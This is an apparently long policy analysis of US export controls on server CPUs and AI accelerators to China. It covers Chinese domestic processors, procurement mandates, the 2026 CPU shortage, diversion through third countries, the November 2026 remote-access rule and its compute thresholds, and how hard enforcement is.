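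RISC-V matters more as protection against future problems with the alternatives. Hygon and Huawei both build on foreign technology and may not be able to get later versions of it. Loongson needs nobody's permission, but it has far fewer partners to help support its instruction set than Arm or x86 has. With RISC-V, Chinese companies can share the cost of the software with one another and with the rest of the world.

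According to 证券时报, dozens of organisations, including China Mobile, China Telecom, ZTE and Alibaba, are helping to develop the next XiangShan core, Kunminghu, and the Ruyi operating system. Bao Yungang, a deputy director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute, compared XiangShan's first products to the first corporate use of Linux in the mid-1990s. The comparison is ambitious, but it also implies that wide adoption would take years, as it did for Linux on servers.

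A server chip built around the C950 or Kunminghu is the most likely to change this. It would need a foundry, and Alibaba would have to persuade its own engineers to move programs that already run on Xeons and on its Arm-based Yitian processors.

### What the state requires

Government buyers have less freedom to choose processors than cloud companies do. In December 2023, China's finance and industry ministries issued purchasing standards for computers and servers. Under these standards, government bodies down to township level must require CPUs and operating systems that have passed a state security evaluation. The first list of approved processors had 18 entries, all from Chinese companies.

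The pressure to use Chinese processors extends beyond government offices. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that officials had told the state-owned telecoms carriers to phase out foreign processors by 2027. China Telecom wanted domestic processors in roughly two-thirds of the 156,000 or so servers in its 2024 tender. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. That report was about accelerators, so it does not show whether these data centres may still use Intel CPUs as host processors.

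Since January 2026, goods that qualify as domestic have also had a 20 per cent price advantage over other goods in government tenders. This is a milder measure, because goods made in a foreign company's factory in China can qualify.

The effect is clearest in desktop computers. The consultancy Sinolytics found that machines with domestic CPUs won 61 per cent of public-sector desktop procurement in 2025, compared with about 20 per cent of the whole market. Their share among other buyers must therefore have been below 20 per cent, so buyers who have a choice still mostly choose desktops with Intel or AMD CPUs. Kunpeng and Hygon were the main winners in the public sector.

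Market shares for servers are harder to establish. Securities Times (证券时报) quotes an industry association's estimate that sales in the "domestic CPU" market reached about 250 billion yuan in 2024. That figure can hardly cover only Chinese-designed server and desktop CPUs, since Hygon, one of the leading suppliers, had revenue of only about 9 billion yuan that year, including its accelerators. The estimate probably includes other kinds of chips or foreign brands.

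### Buying Intel and AMD through a shortage

The CPU shortage of 2026 tested how readily Chinese companies would switch to domestic processors. In February, Reuters reported that Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months. The report, which RTÉ carried as *Intel, AMD notify customers in China of lengthy waits for CPUs*, says Intel was rationing fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and that its server products generally cost over 10 per cent more in China. Delivery of some AMD products took eight to ten weeks. The causes were commercial. Intel had production problems, TSMC was prioritizing AI chips, and demand from AI agents was growing.

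By July, Intel and AMD were signing longer purchase commitments with Chinese server customers. AsiaOne's *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (2026) reports the terms, which two sources gave to Reuters. Most agreements covered about a year, although the companies had discussed two years or longer with some customers. The agreements typically fixed volume but not price. One source said the prices of some CPUs in China had risen more than 40 per cent since January, and that prices of some products were rising by more than 10 per cent a month.

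A customer who promises to buy for a year without knowing the price must expect the alternatives to be worse, so Chinese processors are not yet full substitutes for these customers and these tasks. But the price rise makes the gap look larger than it is. If CPUs make up a fifth of a server's cost, a 40 per cent increase in their price adds 8 per cent to the cost of the server, and much less in a machine with eight accelerators. A company could rationally pay that to avoid porting its software, even if a Chinese chip ran the ported software almost as well.

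The commitments also help buyers secure scarce chips, and fear of a future ban would give them another reason to stock up. The commitments therefore do not show that Chinese customers trust the US government not to restrict CPU exports.

According to 证券时报, Loongson's chairman, Hu Weiwu, said in May that rising foreign prices had led development teams in the Pearl River Delta to approach the company. He said Loongson would use the opportunity to win customers instead of raising its own prices. Teams that evaluate a processor may not go on to order it for a data centre, and many of these teams may build industrial equipment, Loongson's traditional market.

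Hygon's sales are firmer evidence. Its revenue, which includes accelerators, rose by 57 per cent in 2025, to 14.4 billion yuan, and by 68 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Its gross margin fell from 61.2 to 55.6 per cent over the year to that quarter, which 盖 and 邹 (2026) attribute partly to higher costs from tight packaging and testing capacity. Hygon can evidently sell more chips, but it cannot expand as cheaply as a designer with free access to foundries.

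Chinese companies bought more processors from both domestic and foreign suppliers. When demand exceeds supply, a domestic supplier can grow quickly without taking orders that Intel could have filled.

### The argument that controls speed up substitution

Many opponents of wider controls argue that restrictions push China to do without American chips. Applied to CPUs, the argument is that Chinese companies that fear a cut-off will move their orders to domestic designers. Those orders would pay for better chips, which would attract further orders. American companies would lose revenue they need for research, and Washington would lose leverage, since a threat to withhold CPUs works only on customers who need them.

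In making this argument, CSET named Loongson, T-Head and Huawei's HiSilicon as likely beneficiaries and expected the effect to grow as more CPUs passed the thresholds. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a similar case about accelerators and recommends selling China highly capable chips, but not the best ones.

Whether Chinese companies switch to domestic processors depends on how much they fear losing access to imported ones, which is hard to observe. A cloud company does not have to explain why it ordered Kunpeng servers, and it may give whatever reason suits Beijing. Huawei had an obvious reason to make its own laptop processor after the United States revoked Intel's licences to supply it. Most Chinese companies have never lost access to ordinary server CPUs, and their purchases in 2026 suggest that they still value the convenience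 of imported CPUs more than they fear losing them.

There is better evidence that orders fund development. *双芯驱动+生态共赢，25年&26Q1增长动能强劲* (2026), a broker's note, reports that Hygon spent about 4.6 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 31.78 per cent of its revenue. That was about 1.1 billion yuan more than in 2024, an increase of almost a third. Revenue grew by about 5.2 billion yuan, so roughly a fifth of the extra revenue went to research and development. Some of this spending was on accelerators rather than CPUs, and more money would not get Chinese foundries the manufacturing equipment they lack.

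*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington technology-policy institute ITIF, cites Huawei's Ascend accelerators as an example of controls speeding up Chinese progress. TSMC made the Ascend 910 in 2019. After the restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 was making the slightly improved 910B. The case is at least as good an example of delay, because Huawei spent those years getting back to roughly where it had been, though it gained a domestic manufacturer in the process. It can therefore support either side of the debate, depending on whether the next three years or the next ten matter more.

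### What American companies could lose

China's share of Intel's revenue has fallen from the 27 per cent that CSET cited for 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to Intel's annual report for that year. OpenCapital's *China Including Hong Kong* gives Intel's Chinese revenue for the earlier years, and edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting* reproduces AMD's figures:

| Revenue billed to China | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
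|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $14.9 billion (27%) | $15.5 billion (29%) | About $12.7 billion (24%) |
| AMD | $3.4 billion (15%) | $6.2 billion (24%) | $7.8 billion (22%) |
| Both | $18.3 billion | $21.8 billion | About $20 billion |

Intel's revenue from China fell by about 40 per cent in four years, from $21.1 billion in 2021. Chinese substitutes do not account for all of this fall. Intel's worldwide revenue fell by about a third in the same period, and AMD's Chinese revenue more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so some of Intel's lost business must have gone to AMD, another American company. Together, the two companies earned more from China in 2025 than in 2023.

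The figures also overstate how much a control on server CPUs would cost. They count sales by billing address, so they include chips for laptops that Chinese factories assemble and export. Intel reported 2025 revenue of $32.2 billion from PC chips and $16.9 billion from data centres and AI. If China accounted for the same share of data-centre and AI revenue as of Intel's total revenue, it contributed about $4 billion. AMD's total includes graphics chips and accelerators, with about $390 million from its MI308 accelerator in the last quarter of 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *AMD*.

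Four billion dollars would still be a serious loss for Intel, which has to pay for new factories whether or not it can fill them. But during a shortage, Intel and AMD could sell many of the same processors elsewhere, so the loss would hurt more once supply caught up with demand.

Hygon's revenue in 2025 was about $2 billion, a tenth of what Intel and AMD billed to China. A broad ban on American server CPUs would give Chinese designers far more orders than they could fill at first. It would therefore encourage substitution the most but also, for a few years, do the most damage to Chinese companies that needed CPUs.

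The argument about leverage can be taken too far. If the United States never restricts CPUs because it fears losing the ability to do so, that ability has little use except as a threat.

### Would Beijing do it anyway?

Supporters of controls reply that China was already determined to replace foreign chips. ITIF itself reports that China's central government created chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, and that it aims to meet at least 70 per cent of the country's semiconductor needs domestically by the end of the decade. ITIF also says China aims to make products good enough to replace imports, which is the standard that matters for a host CPU.

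Loongson released its first processor in 2002, and the first fund was also set up before the United States refused Intel a licence for Tianhe-2. The 2023 purchasing standards favour Chinese processors even over imports that need no licence, so loosening American controls on AMD's EPYC processors would not put them on the approved list.

This shows that China would have pursued self-reliance without the controls of 2022, but not that it would have moved as fast. The second and third funds were larger than the first, and both came after the United States temporarily cut ZTE off from its American suppliers in 2018 and BIS listed Huawei in 2019. These restrictions may have persuaded officials to spend more, or a growing industry may have needed more money. The dates are consistent with both explanations.

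Comparing host CPUs with accelerators is a better test, because Beijing wants domestic versions of both while Washington mainly restricts accelerators. If American controls drive substitution, Chinese accelerators should gain share faster than Chinese CPUs among private buyers. The available figures are consistent with this, as Chinese suppliers hold nearly 41 per cent of the AI accelerator market, while domestic CPUs are in about 20 per cent of desktops. But desktop figures are a poor guide to servers, and Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, even those Washington permits. The gap in domestic CPUs' share between public-sector desktops and the whole desktop market is stronger evidence for the effect of procurement policy, because most buyers face the same American controls.

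Monthly server orders by type of buyer would be better evidence of why Chinese buyers switch to domestic processors. Suppose BIS tightened controls on Xeons above the 3A090 thresholds and left EPYCs alone. If private cloud companies replaced only the restricted Xeons, and did so with EPYCs, the rule would have moved business from one American supplier to another. If they also cut their EPYC orders in favour of Hygon or Kunpeng, although prices and delivery times had not changed, that would be good evidence of the fear that CSET describes. If only ministries and state companies switched, and had been switching at the same rate before the rule, Beijing's policy would be the better explanation.

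## Supply and computing access through third countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy a foreign processor directly, and does not want a domestic one, may still be able to get or use a foreign one in another country. This is usually legal for ordinary server CPUs. For advanced accelerators it often breaks US law, and some previously legal uses have required a licence since November 2026.

### Four routes

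A supplier outside the United States can sell a Chinese company any processor that needs no licence. Arm's sale of its AGI CPU to ByteDance appears to be an example, and a distributor in Singapore could sell AMD's EPYC CPUs to a Chinese bank. But the foreign direct product rule applies to advanced accelerators worldwide, so a foreign supplier, like a US one, generally needs a licence to sell them to a Chinese company.

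Reselling a processor without a required licence is illegal. An ordinary CPU requires a licence only if the buyer is on the Entity List, the use is military or the destination is a country such as Russia, but a controlled accelerator normally requires one for any sale to a Chinese company.

A Chinese company may also have a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia that buys processors and runs them there. The chips never enter China, but the company controls them. Alternatively, the company can rent computing time over the internet from someone else's data centre abroad.

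| Route | Ordinary server CPU | Controlled accelerator | Whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale by a non-US supplier | Legal for most Chinese buyers | Needs a licence | Depends on the chips inside |
| Resale against the rules | Only where the buyer, use or destination is restricted | Any unlicensed sale to a Chinese company | The usual form in recent prosecutions |
| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | Legal, unless the subsidiary is itself on the Entity List | Needs a licence in every country | Depends on the chips inside |
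| Remote use of a data centre abroad | Legal | The data centre's supplier needs a licence above a threshold | Depends on the chips inside |

Entry 4A090 covers a server with controlled accelerators as a whole, including host CPUs that would usually need no licence in another machine.

### Intel and AMD processors in Russia

Russia offers better evidence than China of how well a ban on ordinary CPUs would work. Chinese trade data cannot show this, because most of China's trade in those CPUs is legal. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted Russia's access to ordinary processors as well as advanced ones, which is roughly what Arm's Rene Haas said a ban on CPUs for AI would require.

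*How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) compares UN trade data, in which each country reports its own exports, with Russian customs data on imports. Both sets of data cover four categories of chips that Western governments consider most important for Russian weapons, one of which is processors and controllers.

The UN and Russian data differ on whether the trade shrank. In the UN data, exports to Russia in 2022 and 2023 were between a third and a half of their pre-invasion level. In the Russian data, imports rose from $50–150 million a month in 2020 and 2021 to almost $300 million in December 2022, fell to about $200 million a month in early to mid-2023, then came close to $300 million again that December. The Russian figures are probably more accurate, because traders who break sanctions have a reason to hide the destination when goods leave but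 less reason to hide the goods when they arrive in Russia.

Most of the chips came through Hong Kong and mainland China, from small trading companies that often disappeared after the US Treasury sanctioned them. Other transit countries mattered much less, and their combined exports peaked at almost $10 million a month in early 2023. Some versions of the customs data show imports from Hong Kong collapsing in March 2023 and imports from Malaysia, Taiwan, Vietnam, Thailand and the United States replacing them, but Kossek and Stewart looked up the suppliers' locations and found that nearly all were still in Hong Kong.

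Intel, AMD, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments together accounted for 60.6 per cent of the imports in 2022 and 40.5 per cent in 2023, when more records omitted the brand. An earlier Reuters investigation, summarised by The Moscow Times, used customs records from three commercial providers and found that at least $777 million of products from companies such as Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments had reached Russia through Hong Kong, Turkey and Estonia, an EU member. The three companies said they had not shipped products to Russia. Bloomberg later saw classified Russian customs data showing $1.7 billion of chip imports in the first nine months of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia buys chips from Intel, AMD, and others to fuel war efforts*. More than half came from American and European companies.

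All these totals include many chips that are not CPUs. Figures for CPUs alone come from Russia's customs service, through the newspaper Kommersant. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%* gives the totals for both brands:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors imported | 537,000 | 37,000 |
| Declared value | 6.3 billion roubles | 439 million roubles |
| Average per processor | About 11,700 roubles | About 11,900 roubles |

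The 2024 total was roughly 20,000 Intel and 17,000 AMD processors. Notebookcheck also reports that volumes had already fallen by 64 to 70 per cent in 2023. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the controls eventually stopped almost all the trade.

Russian computer makers dispute the official count, which shows processor supply falling by 93 per cent in a year, and some reported record purchases. TrendForce reported that Anton Gromov, an executive at a Russian technology company, said processors often do not appear on delivery documents. This may be because customs officers record a CPU inside a computer as part of the computer. Gromov also said that common chips cost only slightly more than before. Prices should have jumped if supply had fallen that much, unless dealers had large stocks, so the official count probably misses many processors.

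Most of these chips were probably not for servers, even if some importers declared less than they paid. The average price was about 11,800 roubles, or roughly $130, which was the price of a cheap desktop processor, whereas server CPUs often cost thousands of dollars.

The controls made Russian imports more expensive. Kossek and Stewart found that the value of Russia's chip imports rose while their total weight fell slightly, though a shift to more complex chips would have the same effect. CEPII (2025), a French institute for international economics, found that prices rose by 12 per cent for Russian imports as a whole. Ito (2026), in *EU’s Export Embargoes on Russia*, found a similar diversion of trade in goods with possible military uses. Direct exports from the EU fell sharply, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea increased their sales of comparable goods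 to Russia.

A premium of 12 per cent would not deter Chinese cloud companies, which kept buying server CPUs in 2026 even as some prices rose by more than 40 per cent. Quantity and reliability would be larger problems, because a cloud company may need tens of thousands of identical processors on a fixed date, with a warranty, and a chain of short-lived trading companies would struggle to provide that. The Russian records show widespread evasion of a broad ban, but not that smugglers could equip a large data centre with server CPUs.

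### Why a CPU is harder to trace than an accelerator

The supply chain for AI accelerators is complicated, but it starts with very few sellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's customers buy from the company itself, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors but many small resellers around the world. CPUs pass through similar channels and also reach ordinary shops, repair firms and the second-hand market.

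Suspicious orders are harder to notice for server CPUs than for GPUs because server CPUs have more legitimate buyers. A small trading company that orders 500 H100s would raise questions about how it will power them, but it could plausibly want 500 server CPUs to run clients' websites or accounting systems. Customs codes don't help, because server CPUs and washing machine controllers both fall under the category for processors and controllers.

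Checks also cost more, relative to the server's price, for CPU servers than for AI servers. If it costs $2,000 to confirm where a server is and who uses it, the check costs 0.5 per cent of the price of a $400,000 AI server but 13 per cent of the price of a $15,000 server with two CPUs. Inspectors would have to make millions of such checks a year to cover the world's CPU servers.

Some server CPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can, so a manufacturer could in principle track them too. But the manufacturer would have to persuade banks, hospitals and governments to let their ordinary servers report to an American company. By contrast, an operator of a few thousand GPUs may accept that condition to get scarce chips.

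### Smuggled AI servers

The best-documented cases of illegal resale involve accelerators, usually inside complete servers. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips over mobile networks, lists several. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping controlled Nvidia GPUs to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers, some with A100 and H100 GPUs, went to China through Singapore and Malaysia with false paperwork about who would use them. Investigators had to reconstruct the shipments from transport and payment records months or years later.

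Prosecutions cover only the cases that investigators found. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that, in total, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. If all the chips were in such servers, 1.5 gigawatts would amount to about 150,000 servers, with 1.2 million GPUs and 300,000 host CPUs. Newer GPUs draw more power, so the real numbers are probably lower. Each server would come with its own CPUs, so a separate ban on server CPUs would do little to stop it from working.

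The public part of their evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China. Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to, while China records imports by the country where they were made. If Taiwanese factories ship $1 million of servers directly to China and $74 million to Malaysia, and Malaysian buyers send all of those on to China, Taiwan correctly reports $1 million and China correctly reports $75 million.

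The ratio therefore shows that servers reach China indirectly, but not that anyone broke the law, because the customs code covers ordinary servers as well as AI servers. In the example, the whole $74 million could be CPU servers that any Chinese company may buy.

Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to the price per unit. For Indonesia and Malaysia, the average trade value per unit is $350,000 to $450,000, after a steep rise in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these machines must have contained accelerators, unless exporters declared whole racks of ordinary servers as single units. This is much stronger evidence than the ratio, but it doesn't show whether the machines were licensed. Chinese figures for goods made in Taiwan would also include any accelerators that BIS had licensed.

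Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, which would draw about 275 megawatts, less than a fifth of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must depend on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data, which it sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which the trade figures for South-East Asia would not capture.

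### What BIS told foreign subsidiaries in May 2026

A Chinese company would not need to smuggle accelerators if it could buy them openly for its office in Singapore. In November 2023, BIS tried to prevent such purchases by requiring a licence for advanced computing items bound for any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The requirement applied wherever the buyer's office or data centre was located.

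The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement into its worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement had lapsed as well. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it had remained in force throughout. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence to receive H100s, just as its parent did. BIS added that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing equipment they already had.

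The guidance covered only advanced computing items, so it did not stop the subsidiary from buying ordinary EPYCs. The suspended rule on affiliates of listed companies would also cover ordinary CPUs, but it would not apply to every Chinese subsidiary.

Nor did the guidance stop the subsidiary, or its parent in China, from renting H100s that a Malaysian company owned.

### Renting computing power abroad

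BIS had for years treated such rentals as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore train a model on rented chips that it could not import, because the rental did not count as an export.

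The November 2026 rule narrows this freedom by controlling the chips rather than the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered items are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster, the covered items are chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and computers in entry 4A090. The rule also covers related software and technology, and products that meet the same performance limits but appear elsewhere on the control list, for example because they contain encryption.

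Several details make the control harder to avoid. BIS counts indirect access, such as a Chinese customer renting through an intermediary, and counts data centres together if they share work over a network. A later change of customer can also require a licence. For example, if a data centre buys its chips for a Japanese bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, its owner or operator must apply. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

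BIS reviews applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

The rule has a large geographical gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules do not easily apply to these data centres because the chips never leave the country.

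### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship covered items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and can add others. This requirement does not apply if the user or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that this exclusion depends on monthly reports.

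If an American cloud company and a Malaysian firm ordered the same H100 servers for neighbouring data centres in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, the American company's supplier could ship them and file reports, while the Malaysian firm's supplier would have to wait for a licence. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so the American company would still need a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer. Neither order would need a licence if the servers had EPYC CPUs and no accelerators.

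In July 2026 BIS eased export controls for the United Arab Emirates, giving the country's government and approved companies access to advanced computing items without a licence under an AI agreement between the US and UAE governments. A country's treatment therefore depends partly on what it has negotiated, as well as on the risk of diversion.

### How many chips reach 12 million TPP?

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting a feature that skips zeros. The sum is:

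- 1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore takes a data centre over the threshold. Housing that many GPUs takes 95 eight-GPU servers, with 190 host CPUs. Renting these servers at Amazon's price of $55.04 an hour each would cost about $46 million a year, so the rule affects well-funded AI companies and not students or small start-ups.

The same method gives very different numbers for other processors:

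| Processor | TPP | Number needed to exceed the threshold | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 334 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, 128 cores | 6,711 | 1,789 | Yes, on this calculation |
| AMD EPYC 9965, 192 cores | 1,455 | 8,248 | No |

A data centre with about 900 two-processor Xeon servers and no accelerators could need a licence to serve Chinese customers, because the Xeon exceeds the 3A090 thresholds.

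The EPYC's TPP has no legal effect, because the licence requirement applies only to exports of covered items. A data centre with 100,000 EPYC 9965s would have a total TPP of 145.5 million, 12 times the threshold, but it would contain no covered items. Its owner could rent all 19.2 million cores to one Chinese company. If BIS counted ordinary CPUs towards the total, this would matter only in data centres that also had covered chips, and the effect would be small. In the H100 example, the 190 host CPUs would add about 2 per cent if they were EPYCs.

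A Chinese company could run its model on accelerators in China and rent CPUs abroad for the tools its agents use. A signal takes tens of milliseconds to travel from southern China to Singapore and back, which hardly matters for a program that takes several seconds to compile. The arrangement would suit compiling code and searching public documents better than work on sensitive data, which the company might not want to send abroad. The company would still need CPUs in China to launch GPU kernels, because those CPUs have to be next to the GPUs. If the United States banned sales of ordinary CPUs to China, it would need a new rule on remote access to stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad.

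### Can BIS enforce these rules?

Export controls govern sales, and BIS learns little about a chip after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls assume someone can verify users after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent equivalent access through the cloud, but provide no way to do any of these.

The knowledge standard makes this harder because, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, it usually protects Nvidia and the server builders from liability for what a reseller does. The reseller is liable under US law, but American prosecutors may have to extradite it. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald do not expect to be enough.

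Inspections can fail to detect smuggling. Three men linked to Super Micro are charged with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, inspectors saw non-working copies in place of servers that had already been shipped there.

Avellar and Grunewald reply that an imperfect check can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive. They recommend combining several methods and having exporters and independent auditors do much of the checking. One of their more promising methods measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server nearby. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem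 farther away by delaying its response, but not closer. BIS could use this method to decide where to send inspectors.

The method doesn't identify who is using the chip. To enforce the remote-access rule, BIS would also need checks on customers and their owners, and audits of how much computing each cloud company provides to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate both as only moderately effective. A cloud company already knows how much it bills each customer, so the amount of computing is easier to check than the customer's real owner.

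BIS's legal authority is uncertain too. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, argues that current law does not clearly cover rented computing. The House has passed a bill to fix this, but the Senate has not. BIS avoided part of the problem by regulating the export and use of the chips. Its position is weaker when a data centre bought its chips before the rule and does not plan to buy more, because the threat of future export restrictions then has little effect.

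Better technology would not solve delays like the one in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and its agents made on-site checks with the Singapore police in June 2025. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until late November 2026. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid upsetting relations with China. Officials had been suspicious for two years, so the delay cannot have been only a failure of detection.

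Other governments can make enforcement easier. Malaysia responded to the listing by telling its data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed and six related companies, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). It has a strong incentive to cooperate, because BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

### Who bears the cost

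Malaysia also has much to lose from the rule itself. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2 per cent of the national total. Mustaffa quotes a property consultant in Johor who says that projects that rely on Chinese customers could struggle to get finance. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thinks that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries and that banks have suspended loans.

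The estimate of half may overstate the loss. The same manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to secure the price, so some of the missing capacity was speculative. Licences are also still possible, the remote-access rule exempts commercial recommender systems, and data centres that mainly use ordinary CPUs should be largely unaffected. But a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers still has to apply for a licence to receive accelerators that its American competitor can receive without one. This is hard to justify to Malaysia except as a consequence of how its neighbours and its own customers behave.

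The other major objection is that stricter enforcement would push China to make more of its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) makes it possible to test this argument with numbers. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese companies under two policies. In the more permissive one, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200. Strict enforcement doubles the American lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, the result depends heavily on Chinese factories:

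| American lead in 2030 | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| More permissive policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese chip production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. But strict enforcement might itself cause China to expand production successfully. If China would not have done so under the permissive policy, the U.S. lead in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years, and China would have gained a stronger chip industry. It is doubtful that enforcement would have so large an effect while Chinese factories cannot buy the equipment they need.
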